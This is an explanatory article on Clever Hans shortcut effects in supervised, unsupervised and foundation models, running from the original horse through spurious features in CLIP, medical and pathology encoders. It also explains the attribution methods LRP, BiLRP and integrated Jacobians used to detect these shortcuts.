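# Clever Hans effects in unsupervised and foundation models

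## What the Clever Hans effect is, and what unsupervised models do

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gives the right answer by relying on something unrelated to the task. For example, an image classifier may label photographs of horses correctly because many of them have a copyright line in one corner. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the fault, which appears only when the copyright line is missing or is on a picture of something else. Researchers first described the effect in supervised models, which learn one task from labeled examples. It also occurs in unsupervised models, which learn from data without task labels. The effect can do wider damage in unsupervised models because developers build many other models on them.

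### The horse

The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that lived in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, gave him lessons, and Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to add, read, spell and name the weekday on which a date fell. Thousands of people watched him, and none could spot a signal giving him the answers. Hans even answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported finding no trickery.

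The psychologist Carl Stumpf pursued the matter, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that autumn. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reports a test in which Hans had to tap the number on a card. He got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result.

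Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not, so the signal had to be visual. Pfungst found it by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, which made Hans start tapping. When the count reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head up very slightly, which made Hans stop. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Finally, Pfungst gave the signal on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

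Later retellings often speak of facial expressions. Pfungst located the signal in the movement of the head, though raised eyebrows seemed to work too.

Every stranger who tested Hans also gave him the cue, so testing him with more strangers would never have shown that he relied on it. That required trials that separated the cue from the correct answer.

### A classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

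The standard example in machine learning also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network. The two did about equally well on horses. In the study's 2019 preprint, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45 and the network 81.60, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks the true horse pictures above the rest.

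To find out what each classifier relied on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the pixels of the image to produce a heatmap. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about one-fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Nobody had noticed the tags while the collection served as a standard benchmark.

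Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the cue by hand, as Pfungst had done. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly that the tag changes the answer.

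The tag alone cannot explain a score of 80, because it appears on only one picture in five. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding tournaments, and there the classifier relied on hurdles and similar scenery. The team grouped the heatmaps by similarity, a procedure they named spectral relevance analysis, and found four ways of recognising a horse: a horse with its rider, riding scenery, a tag in an upright picture and a tag in a wide one. The neural network, meanwhile, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, the filler pixels that make a rectangular picture square, which for aeroplanes were mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye.

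### Shortcuts and overfitting

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) precisely defines what went wrong here. A task maps input features to a target, such as the contents of a photograph to the label "horse". The relevant features are those that people intend the model to use. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. A feature with such a correlation is called a spurious feature, and a shortcut is a model's reliance on one.

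Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. The lake behind a duck is spurious for someone sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds by appearance, but relevant for someone sorting the same pictures by habitat. Ducks and lakes go together in nature, and the survey's term for such a correlation is "world-induced". The link between horses and copyright tags is "sampling-induced" because it came from the way people gathered the pictures, and a different collection might not have it.

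The survey treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another term for taking a shortcut. The term is more useful if it is kept for shortcuts that lead to the right output, because a right output hides the fault. When the model classified the Ferrari as a horse, the same shortcut produced an obvious error.

Shortcuts differ from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, called the held-out test set. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on the held-out ones. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on both, because a random split puts the spurious feature in both parts.

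Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the difference with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer matched shape. It had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape, as intended, would have fitted the training pictures equally well. So would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A held-out test from the same source could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

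Geirhos and colleagues also cite a real case, a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The literature sometimes blurs the line between Clever Hans effects and overfitting. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that their horse classifier had "overfitted", with the quotation marks in the original. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, express the damage from shortcuts as a large gap between a model's test error and its training error. They specify that the test data comes from a changed source, and the formula works only in that case. On a random split, the gap can be close to zero even when the model relies fully on the shortcut.

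### Models trained without task labels

Labels cost money, and there may be few of them for a new disease or a rare factory defect. Unsupervised models are trained without labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in two types of these models, encoders and anomaly detectors.

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder should give similar embeddings to inputs that are alike in some useful way, though a single entry rarely means much by itself. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 2), this gives 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The similarity of two images x and x′ is then y = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, where Φ is the encoder.

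SimCLR, one of the encoders that Kauffmann and colleagues examined, learns similarity from pairs of images that the training program makes. The program crops each image, shifts its colours and blurs it to produce two altered versions, or views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form a negative pair. Training makes the embeddings in a positive pair more similar and those in a negative pair less similar, so it is called contrastive training. Without negative pairs, the network could meet the goal perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. Barlow Twins also makes the embeddings of two views of an image more similar, but it prevents collapse without negative pairs by training the entries of the embedding to encode different things.

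OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and other captions. The captions are a kind of label, but nobody wrote them for a particular task, and in that sense CLIP is unsupervised.

Models like these are foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then reuse in several ways. Zero-shot use involves no further training. To sort photographs into horses and cars with CLIP, a user writes the captions "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a car", computes the embedding of each, and assigns each photograph to the caption whose embedding is more similar to its own. A linear probe needs some labelled examples. The developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a small classifier that computes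 a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each class. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for eight kinds of truck from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Fine-tuning changes the encoder too, by continuing its training on new data. PubMedCLIP, for example, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions.

An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples, such as photographs of faultless bottles, and gives each new input an anomaly score that measures how far it departs from them. In the simplest designs, the score is the distance between the new image and the most similar training images. A factory then sets a threshold and rejects any bottle that scores above it. Learning only from normal examples suits industrial inspection, where defects are rare and take many forms.

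### Layer-wise relevance propagation

An attribution divides a model's output into the contributions of its input features. LRP computes one by working backwards through the network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up the values from the layer below with certain weights and passes the result on through a fixed function. LRP starts with the output score and shares it out among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every step, so the relevance scores of the pixels add up to the output:

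R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Take a horse score that is a weighted sum of three numbers. The numbers measure how strongly an image shows a horse's outline (2), a hurdle (1) and a copyright tag (1), and their weights are 0.5, 1 and 3. The score is

0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

The tag contributed 3 of the 5 and receives 3/5 × 5 = 3 units of relevance, while the outline and the hurdle receive 1 each. With a single sum this merely reads off the terms. The rule becomes useful when there are more layers. Suppose the tag's value of 1 is itself a sum, 0.75 from the pixels of one word and 0.25 from the pixels of another. Its 3 units then split into 2.25 and 0.75, and the four scores 1, 1, 2.25 and 0.75 still add up to 5. In general, a neuron i collects a share from every neuron j that it feeds:

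R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j.

An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In the example, it gives the tag a score of 3 whether or not the photograph has one. LRP gives an absent tag a score of zero because it contributed nothing to the output.

In real networks, some contributions are negative. When these nearly cancel the positive ones, the shares become very large, so practitioners use variants of the rule, one of which counts only positive contributions. Different variants yield different heatmaps. Pathak and colleagues warn that explanation methods often give plausible but misleading results, which is a good reason to check a heatmap by editing the image, as in the Ferrari test.

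LRP also needs a score to divide among the input features. A classifier produces a class score and an anomaly detector produces an anomaly score, but an encoder on its own produces only an embedding. For encoders, researchers therefore use second-order attribution, which divides the similarity score of two inputs among pairs of features, one from each input.

### From training data to downstream classifiers

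A shortcut in an encoder can affect many classifiers, whereas the copyright tag affected only one. The encoder's training data may contain spurious features, and the training method affects how strongly the embedding reflects each of them. Every downstream classifier, meaning a model that a developer trains for one task on the encoder's embeddings, receives only those embeddings as input.

CLIP learned from images and text on the internet. PubMedCLIP was built from CLIP by further training on radiology images, and Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on its embeddings of chest X-rays. They found that PubMedCLIP correctly represented X-rays of two COVID-19 patients as similar, but because of writing that appeared on both images. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, a Berlin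 institute where several of the researchers work, PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP. BIFOLD describes such widely used encoders as "a single point of failure".

A downstream classifier does not necessarily inherit the flaw. If writing is equally common on scans of healthy and sick patients, relying on it does not help the classifier during training. But its developers can check this only if they know about the writing, and they usually start from a finished encoder, without the images it was trained on.

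## Why shortcuts are harder to notice without labels

The COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP seemed to perform well until its developers split the results by where the X-rays came from. Kauffmann and colleagues had merged two collections to imitate the first months of the pandemic, when few COVID-19 scans existed. One held 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken at a single hospital before the pandemic. The other, hosted on GitHub, held 342 scans of COVID-19 patients and 193 of other patients, gathered from many places.

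In the 2024 preprint of the study, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on patients it had not seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds and the share of negative cases that it clears. The results by source were very uneven:

| Test images | Positive | Negative | Balanced accuracy | Negatives called positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
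| All | 70 | 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
| NIH | 0 | 45 | 100% | 0% |
| GitHub | 70 | 25 | 75.2% | 40% |

The perfect NIH score means less than it seems to, because none of the 45 NIH images showed COVID-19 and the classifier only had to answer "no" each time. The 40% false alarm rate on the GitHub negatives is based on only ten of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. But all ten false alarms were on GitHub images and none were on NIH images, which is very unlikely to be chance.

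The training data explains the pattern. Of the 440 GitHub scans used for training, 272 were positive, while none of the 2,552 NIH scans were. A rule that called every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 82% on this test without using any information about the lungs. The classifier did not simply follow this rule, since it correctly classified 15 of the 25 GitHub negatives, but its score of 88.6% is only about 7 points higher.

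Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a second-order attribution method, to find that PubMedCLIP relied on shared writing. Heatmaps of the classifier showed that writing also supported its positive answers. Its negative answers relied on other markings that were always in the upper right corner. Most of the negative training scans came from NIH, and the GitHub negatives had different markings, so the classifier often classified them as positive.

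This explanation fits the errors well, but it rests on heatmaps, and the two collections also differ in their patients, their age and probably their scanners. Erasing the writing and rerunning the classifier would show more directly how much of the problem the writing alone caused.

### No errors to count

A gap between two accuracy figures revealed the problem, but computing them required labels for both COVID-19 and the source of each scan. PubMedCLIP was trained without either label. Its developers could measure how well the model matched images to captions, but any visual feature that helps with matching improves that score, including writing on the scan. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that images and reports from one source may share regularities peculiar to that source, which can make the problem worse. For example, a hospital's habits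 could help a model match that hospital's scans to its reports.

Researchers could check directly whether an encoder gives similar embeddings to similar cases, but a similarity score doesn't show which features produced it. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, one for cloudy lungs and one for printed writing. Two scans with the embedding (3, 1) have a similarity of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and so do two scans with the embedding (1, 3). If all four patients have COVID-19, both scores are right, although the first comes mostly from the lungs and the second mostly from the writing. The difference appears only with a fifth patient, who has clear lungs and a scan covered in writing, (0, 3). That scan has a similarity of 9 to the (1, 3) scans and 3 to the (3, 1) scans.

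Developers of a downstream classifier have labels but can still miss the fault, because they often test on data with the same artifact. Kauffmann and colleagues made the fault easier to see by taking 25 of their 70 negative test images from GitHub, which supplied only about 6% of the negatives in their training data. If the test negatives had followed the training mix, the overall false positive rate would have been about 2.5% instead of 14%, and balanced accuracy about 94%, but the classifier would have performed just as badly on GitHub patients.

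### Whether it is a fault depends on the task

Even if someone establishes that an encoder strongly represents printed writing, that alone does not make the encoder defective, because a feature that is spurious for one task can be useful for another. Writing on a scan is noise for a diagnosis, but someone searching a photo library for a brand wants the encoder to pick up the name on the packaging. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that features that detect people may be useful for many tasks, even though they mislead a fish classifier when anglers hold up their catch.

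The question of whether a learned shortcut is a problem at all has come up most sharply in pathology, where foundation models learn from microscope images of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a signature on the images. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found that every model they audited had picked up these signatures, and then asked whether that was a problem. Self-supervised training, in which a model learns from the images alone, is meant to capture differences between images, and hospitals do produce different images. One could argue that an encoder should represent which hospital an image came from, and that whoever builds a classifier on it should deal with the consequences.

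They believe that an embedding's information about the hospital is hard to separate from its medical information. Hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so cancer risk probably varies by hospital, and nobody can remove the hospital information without affecting the medical information. Their experiments do not test this. The argument is more a reason for caution about the hospital signature than proof that it is a flaw.

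A stated purpose makes it much easier to tell which features are shortcuts. PubMedCLIP is for medical images, and few medical tasks need the writing on a scan, though some do, such as sorting scans by the letter that marks the patient's right side.

### Would labelled tests catch the fault anyway?

Developers can still check for shortcuts by reporting accuracy separately for each subgroup, since labelled medical images exist and linear probes take little compute to train. Kauffmann and colleagues found shortcuts this way.

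It worked because they had merged the collections themselves and so knew which subgroups to compare. A hospital that received the merged images in one folder, with no record of their sources, would have seen only the 88.6% figure.

Chest drains are a useful comparison because people did know to look for them. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, so a drain on an X-ray suggests that someone has already diagnosed the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older classifier that scored 0.940 on scans with drains and 0.770 on scans without. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The paper's own probes, trained on the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical relative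 of CLIP, had a much smaller gap, scoring 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

Even with a known subgroup, the team's check was limited by its drain labels. People had marked drains by hand only on the pneumothorax scans, so the labels for all other scans came from a separate model. Of five scans the team looked at, three were marked "no drain" but had one. Five scans are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to make the subgroup figures doubtful.

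Pedersen and colleagues split a Spanish collection of scans by scanner maker, and one maker's test images included four pneumothorax cases among almost 11,000 scans. That maker's scans also had a letter "R" in the corner. Even a clear difference between the two makers would therefore not have shown whether the encoder relied on image noise from the machine or on the letter.

Plots of the embeddings have a similar limitation. A common method, t-SNE, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together, so that each image becomes a dot. Kauffmann and colleagues coloured the dots by source and by diagnosis and found that the clusters matched the source better. They note that such a plot can show how prominent a feature is only after someone has identified the feature and coloured the dots by it. Without the colours, someone could look for what the images in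 each cluster have in common, but a cluster of hospital scans might equally be a cluster of older patients.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Researchers have checked hospital subgroups most thoroughly, because pathology collections often record which hospital each image came from. De Jong and colleagues took 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of ten publicly available models. The classifiers identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69–83%.

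A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the closest embeddings, so the study could also list the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of those neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours did.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues then built a public benchmark called PathoROB. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), they used it to test 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found robustness problems in all 20. BIFOLD describes one classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness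 and downstream performance* (2026) reported that further training raised the benchmark's main score for every model tested, toward about 0.9 out of 1.

The most detailed audit is by Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They compared 20 pathology encoders on several collections, mainly Camelyon, with 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue. Depending on the encoder, nearest-neighbour classifiers told tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 and identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. Since every encoder represented both tissue type and hospital well, they measured which of the two affected the similarity between patches more.

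For each patch, they found the five closest patches with the same tissue type from a different hospital, and called their average distance d_SO. They also found the five closest patches with the other tissue type from the same hospital, at average distance d_OS. They left out patches from the same slide. The score for the patch is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If matching tissue from another hospital is at a distance of 0.2 and the wrong tissue from the same hospital is at 0.3, the score is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A positive score means the matching tissue is closer, and a negative score means the wrong tissue from the same hospital is closer.

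The median score on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 encoders and was negative for seven of them. For Hibou-L, which had the lowest median, a typical patch was about 2.6 times closer to the wrong tissue from its own hospital than to the right tissue from another. Even for Virchow2, the best encoder by this measure, 12.9% of patches were at least as close to the wrong tissue from their own hospital as to the right tissue from another, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L.

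Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed any of this. Hibou-L and another encoder, CONCH, both separated tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.971, yet CONCH had a median score of 0.20. In the accuracy test, a patch can match tissue from its own hospital that also has the right label, and such patches are usually the nearest ones, so matching by hospital does not lower accuracy. Similarly, Hans could rely on cues because the strangers who questioned him always gave them.

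Grisi and colleagues also included a general encoder trained on everyday photographs. It identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.912, so a model can detect the hospital's signature without any training in pathology. Its median score of 0.05 was better than the medians of at least ten of the specialised encoders.

The problem varied with the data. Only one encoder had a negative median on one of the other two patch collections, and none did on the other, although every encoder did badly on its worst tenth of patches. When the team trained linear probes on data in which hospital and tissue type were increasingly linked, encoders with higher scores lost less accuracy. The rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was between 0.88 and 0.93 on hospitals seen in training, and between 0.64 and 0.85 on unseen ones.

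This analysis required a tissue label and a hospital label for every patch. Grisi and colleagues say their measure cannot find a confounder nobody has specified in advance. They had good labels for a signature pathologists had worried about for years.

### What can stand in for labels

Records of where images came from are the easiest substitute for task labels, if someone kept them and shared them with the images. They need to cover several sources, with enough cases of each kind from each source, or the comparison fails as it did with the four pneumothorax cases. They also need to be accurate. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* treats source information inferred from image metadata only as a proxy for the actual hospital. Even an accurate hospital label combines the scanner, the dyes and the way staff prepare tissue, so it can show that something is wrong but not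 which of these is responsible.

Attribution does not need those records. Kauffmann and colleagues stress that their analysis used neither the source of the images nor a particular downstream task, though they did need some diagnoses to pick pairs of COVID-19 scans. Attribution does require access to the inside of the model, so it cannot be used on encoders that a company offers only as a remote service. It also requires a person who can recognise that a highlighted region is irrelevant. This is easy for writing on an X-ray but would be much harder for a slight purple tint across an entire slide, since every part of the image would be highlighted. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite embeddings in terms of a learned dictionary, can reveal further candidates, but someone still has to judge them.

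The remaining option is to change the input and see what happens to the embedding, as Pfungst did with the questioner's posture. This can work without any task labels, because the tester compares an image with an altered copy of itself. But the tester has to guess what to alter and change nothing else. In pathology, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, criticize evaluations for rarely tying a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. (H&E is hematoxylin and eosin, the standard pair of tissue dyes.) Their protocol simulates staining toward measured targets, so the tester knows how large each change was. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, take a broader approach and test twelve pathology models on eleven kinds of realistic disturbance.

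Some of these controlled tests have gone well. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under different stains and scanners, and found several to be robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. This does not contradict the hospital audits, because changing the stain or scanner leaves the patients and most of the tissue handling unchanged, and a hospital's signature may include those too. A model could pass a scanner test and still group its images by hospital.

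## Explaining why a model judges two inputs similar

Kauffmann and colleagues needed second-order attribution, which scores pairs of features, to find that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays by the writing on them. An ordinary heatmap can account for a classifier's score, which depends on one image, but heatmaps can only partly explain a similarity score because it also depends on which parts of the two images the encoder matches with each other.

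### Why two heatmaps are not enough

Suppose an encoder measures how strongly a photograph shows an object, such as a truck, and how strongly it shows a logo. It outputs

Φ(x) = (object, 2 × logo).

Two photographs that both have the values (1, 1) get the embedding (1, 2), so their similarity is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The encoder gives a logo only twice the weight of an object, but the logos account for 4 of the 5 because the similarity multiplies the logo weights of the two photographs.

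An ordinary heatmap can show part of this. If the second photograph stays fixed, the similarity depends only on the first and equals object + 4 × logo, so LRP gives the object 1 unit of relevance and the logo 4. A heatmap of the second photograph gives the same numbers.

Now take an encoder that outputs a single blended number, (object + 4 × logo) / √5. The two photographs each get √5, and their similarity is again 5. With the second photograph fixed, the similarity is again object + 4 × logo, so the heatmaps are identical to those of the other encoder. The contributions of the pairs are not:

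| Feature in photograph 1 | Feature in photograph 2 | Separate entries | Blended entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | 1 | 0.2 |
| Object | Logo | 0 | 0.8 |
| Logo | Object | 0 | 0.8 |
| Logo | Logo | 4 | 3.2 |
| Total | | 5 | 5 |

For each feature, a heatmap shows the total over all the pairs that include it, so different tables of pairs can produce the same heatmap. Encoders with the same heatmap can still score other inputs differently. For example, a photograph of a truck without a logo and a photograph of a logo without a truck have a similarity of 0 under the first encoder and 0.8 under the blended one.

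Real networks also match unlike things. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) examined similarity scores from the inner layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier. In one pair of photographs, the network matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In another pair, showing two large animals, most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one picture.

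### BiLRP

Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which computes the table of pairs for a deep network. Like LRP, it works backwards from the score layer by layer, but it distributes relevance among pairs of neurons instead of single neurons. One neuron of each pair comes from the network's run on the first image and the other from its run on the second.

At the top, the score is a sum of products, one for each entry m of the embedding:

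y = Σ_m Φ_m(x) Φ_m(x′).

Each entry paired with itself receives its own product as relevance, and pairs of different entries receive none. The next step uses the fact that a neuron's value is a sum of contributions from the layer below. If neuron j in the first run has the value Σ_i z_ij, and neuron j′ in the second has the value Σ_i′ z_i′j′, then their product is the sum of all the terms z_ij z_i′j′. BiLRP shares out the relevance of the pair (j, j′) in proportion to these terms:

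R_ii′ = Σ_jj′ [z_ij z_i′j′ / Σ_ii′ z_ij z_i′j′] R_jj′.

A lower pair therefore receives relevance only if both of its neurons are active and feed a relevant pair above. Eberle and colleagues justify the rule with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its behaviour around a chosen reference point. They choose the point where both upper neurons are just about to switch off. The constant term and the terms for single neurons vanish there, leaving only the terms for pairs.

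Applying this rule directly is impractical because the number of pairs in a layer is the square of the number of neurons. But the fraction in brackets is the product of two ordinary LRP fractions, one for each image. Since the score at the top is a sum over embedding entries, the whole calculation splits up the same way:

R_ii′ = Σ_m LRP_i(Φ_m, x) × LRP_i′(Φ_m, x′).

Here LRP_i(Φ_m, x) is the relevance that ordinary LRP gives to feature i when it explains the m-th entry of the embedding of x. The method computes one LRP map per embedding entry for each image, multiplies the two images' maps for the same entry, and adds up the products.

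In the toy encoder with separate entries, suppose the logo consists of two words, which supply 0.75 and 0.25 of the logo entry's value in the first photograph and 0.5 each in the second. The logo entry equals 2 in both photographs, so LRP gives the words 1.5 and 0.5 in the first photograph and 1 and 1 in the second. Multiplying each word's LRP value in the first photograph by each word's value in the second gives 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 4. The object entry contributes 1 × 1 = 1, so the total is 5.

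An embedding with h entries requires 2h LRP maps for each pair of images. VGG-16's layer 31 has 8,192 values for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, so each pair would require 16,384 maps. Eberle and colleagues randomly projected these values down to 100 and found that the explanations were still detailed enough.

The output is also too large to read directly, since two images of that size have about 268 million pairs of pixels. The team added up the scores within squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 256 squares per image and 65,536 pairs without changing the total. They then dropped the pairs with scores near zero and drew the rest as lines between the two images, red for pairs that raise the similarity and blue for pairs that lower it.

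BiLRP was tested on a task where the right explanation was known. A small neural network was trained to reproduce almost exactly the output of a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits. BiLRP's scores agreed with the true matches better than those of three simpler methods. This is useful evidence, but a network that compares twelve digits is far simpler than CLIP.

They also used BiLRP to compare two layers of VGG-16 on photographs of faces. The similarity at layer 31, the top layer, came from a few features such as the eyes or nose, while the similarity at layer 17 came from much more of the face. This suggested that layer 31 had discarded details that help to identify people. To check this, they trained classifiers on each layer to recognise 605 people. Accuracy was 62% with layer 17 and 19% with layer 31.

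The same study found Clever Hans effects in video. Neighbouring frames had similar embeddings at layer 31, which seemed to show that the network could recognise a moving athlete from one frame to the next. BiLRP attributed a sizable share of the similarity to stationary objects, such as the flag behind a footballer taking a corner kick. In a golf video, it attributed part of the similarity to a small red object in the grass that a viewer would probably have overlooked.

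### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, using pairs of ImageNet photographs from the same class. CLIP correctly represented two garbage trucks as similar, but largely because both photographs had a text logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves.

CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not do well on fish. In pairs of photographs where a person holds up a coho, a kind of salmon, CLIP matched the people's faces, SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched their bodies, and all three largely ignored the fish.

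The team also examined a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet's labels. It relied more on relevant features but had a different weakness, matching parts of one garbage truck with quite different parts of another, such as wheels with a roof, as if all the parts were equivalent. Since all four networks share this architecture, the differences between them must come from how they were trained and on what data.

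The published explanations cover only selected pairs, so they show that these matches occur but not how often. Earlier work had already reported that supervised classifiers relied on logos to recognise garbage trucks, so the truck result gives little evidence about whether BiLRP would help someone find an unknown artifact.

Other evidence supports the truck result. The team pasted a logo onto a copy of every truck photograph and plotted the embeddings of the originals and the copies with t-SNE. CLIP's embeddings formed separate clusters for pictures with and without the logo, but the other three networks' embeddings did not. This is a strong test because each photograph and its copy differ only in the logo. Pasted logos also made a truck classifier built on CLIP noticeably less accurate.

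The corresponding plot for fish is harder to interpret. Photographs with people in them lay close together for every model, but people appear mostly in photographs of a few species, such as tench, sturgeon and coho, so some of the clustering could reflect the species. Editing the person out of each photograph would be a cleaner test, but it is much harder than pasting in a logo.

### Integrated Jacobians

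Eberle and colleagues designed BiLRP for two inputs that pass through the same network, whereas CLIP's image and text encoders are separate networks. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a method for any pair of encoders whose outputs change smoothly enough to have derivatives. The similarity of an image a and a caption b is

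f(a, b) = Σ_k g_k(a) h_k(b),

where g is the image encoder, h is the text encoder and k runs over the entries of the embeddings.

The method needs a reference for each input that carries no information. Moeller and colleagues use a black image, r_a, and a caption made of filler tokens, r_b. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The derivation starts from four scores:

D = f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b).

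This formula takes the score of the real pair and subtracts the score the caption gets with a black image and the score the image gets with an empty caption. Both subtracted scores include the score of the black image with the empty caption, so the last term adds that back once. D is the part of the score that requires both the image and the caption.

The change in a function between two points equals the integral of its derivative along a path between them. Applying this once to the image and once to the caption turns D into a double integral:

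D = Σ_ij ∫∫ [∂²f(x, y) / ∂x_i ∂y_j] dx_i dy_j.

Here x moves from the black image to the real one, and y moves from the empty caption to the real one. The image encoder never sees the caption and the text encoder never sees the image, so g_k depends only on x and h_k only on y. The double integral therefore splits into a product of two single ones:

D = Σ_k [Σ_i ∫ (∂g_k/∂x_i) dx_i] × [Σ_j ∫ (∂h_k/∂y_j) dy_j].

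This step would fail for a model that mixes image and text before comparing them.

Moeller and colleagues then choose straight paths. For the image, this means x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α going from 0 to 1. Along this path, each integral becomes the total change in the input feature multiplied by an average derivative. The table of these averages is the integrated Jacobian:

J^a_ki = ∫₀¹ [∂g_k(x(α)) / ∂x_i] dα.

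The text encoder has a corresponding table J^b_kj. Together they give the attribution matrix, which contains one score for each pair of image feature i and text feature j:

A_ij = (a − r_a)_i × [Σ_k J^a_ki J^b_kj] × (b − r_b)_j.

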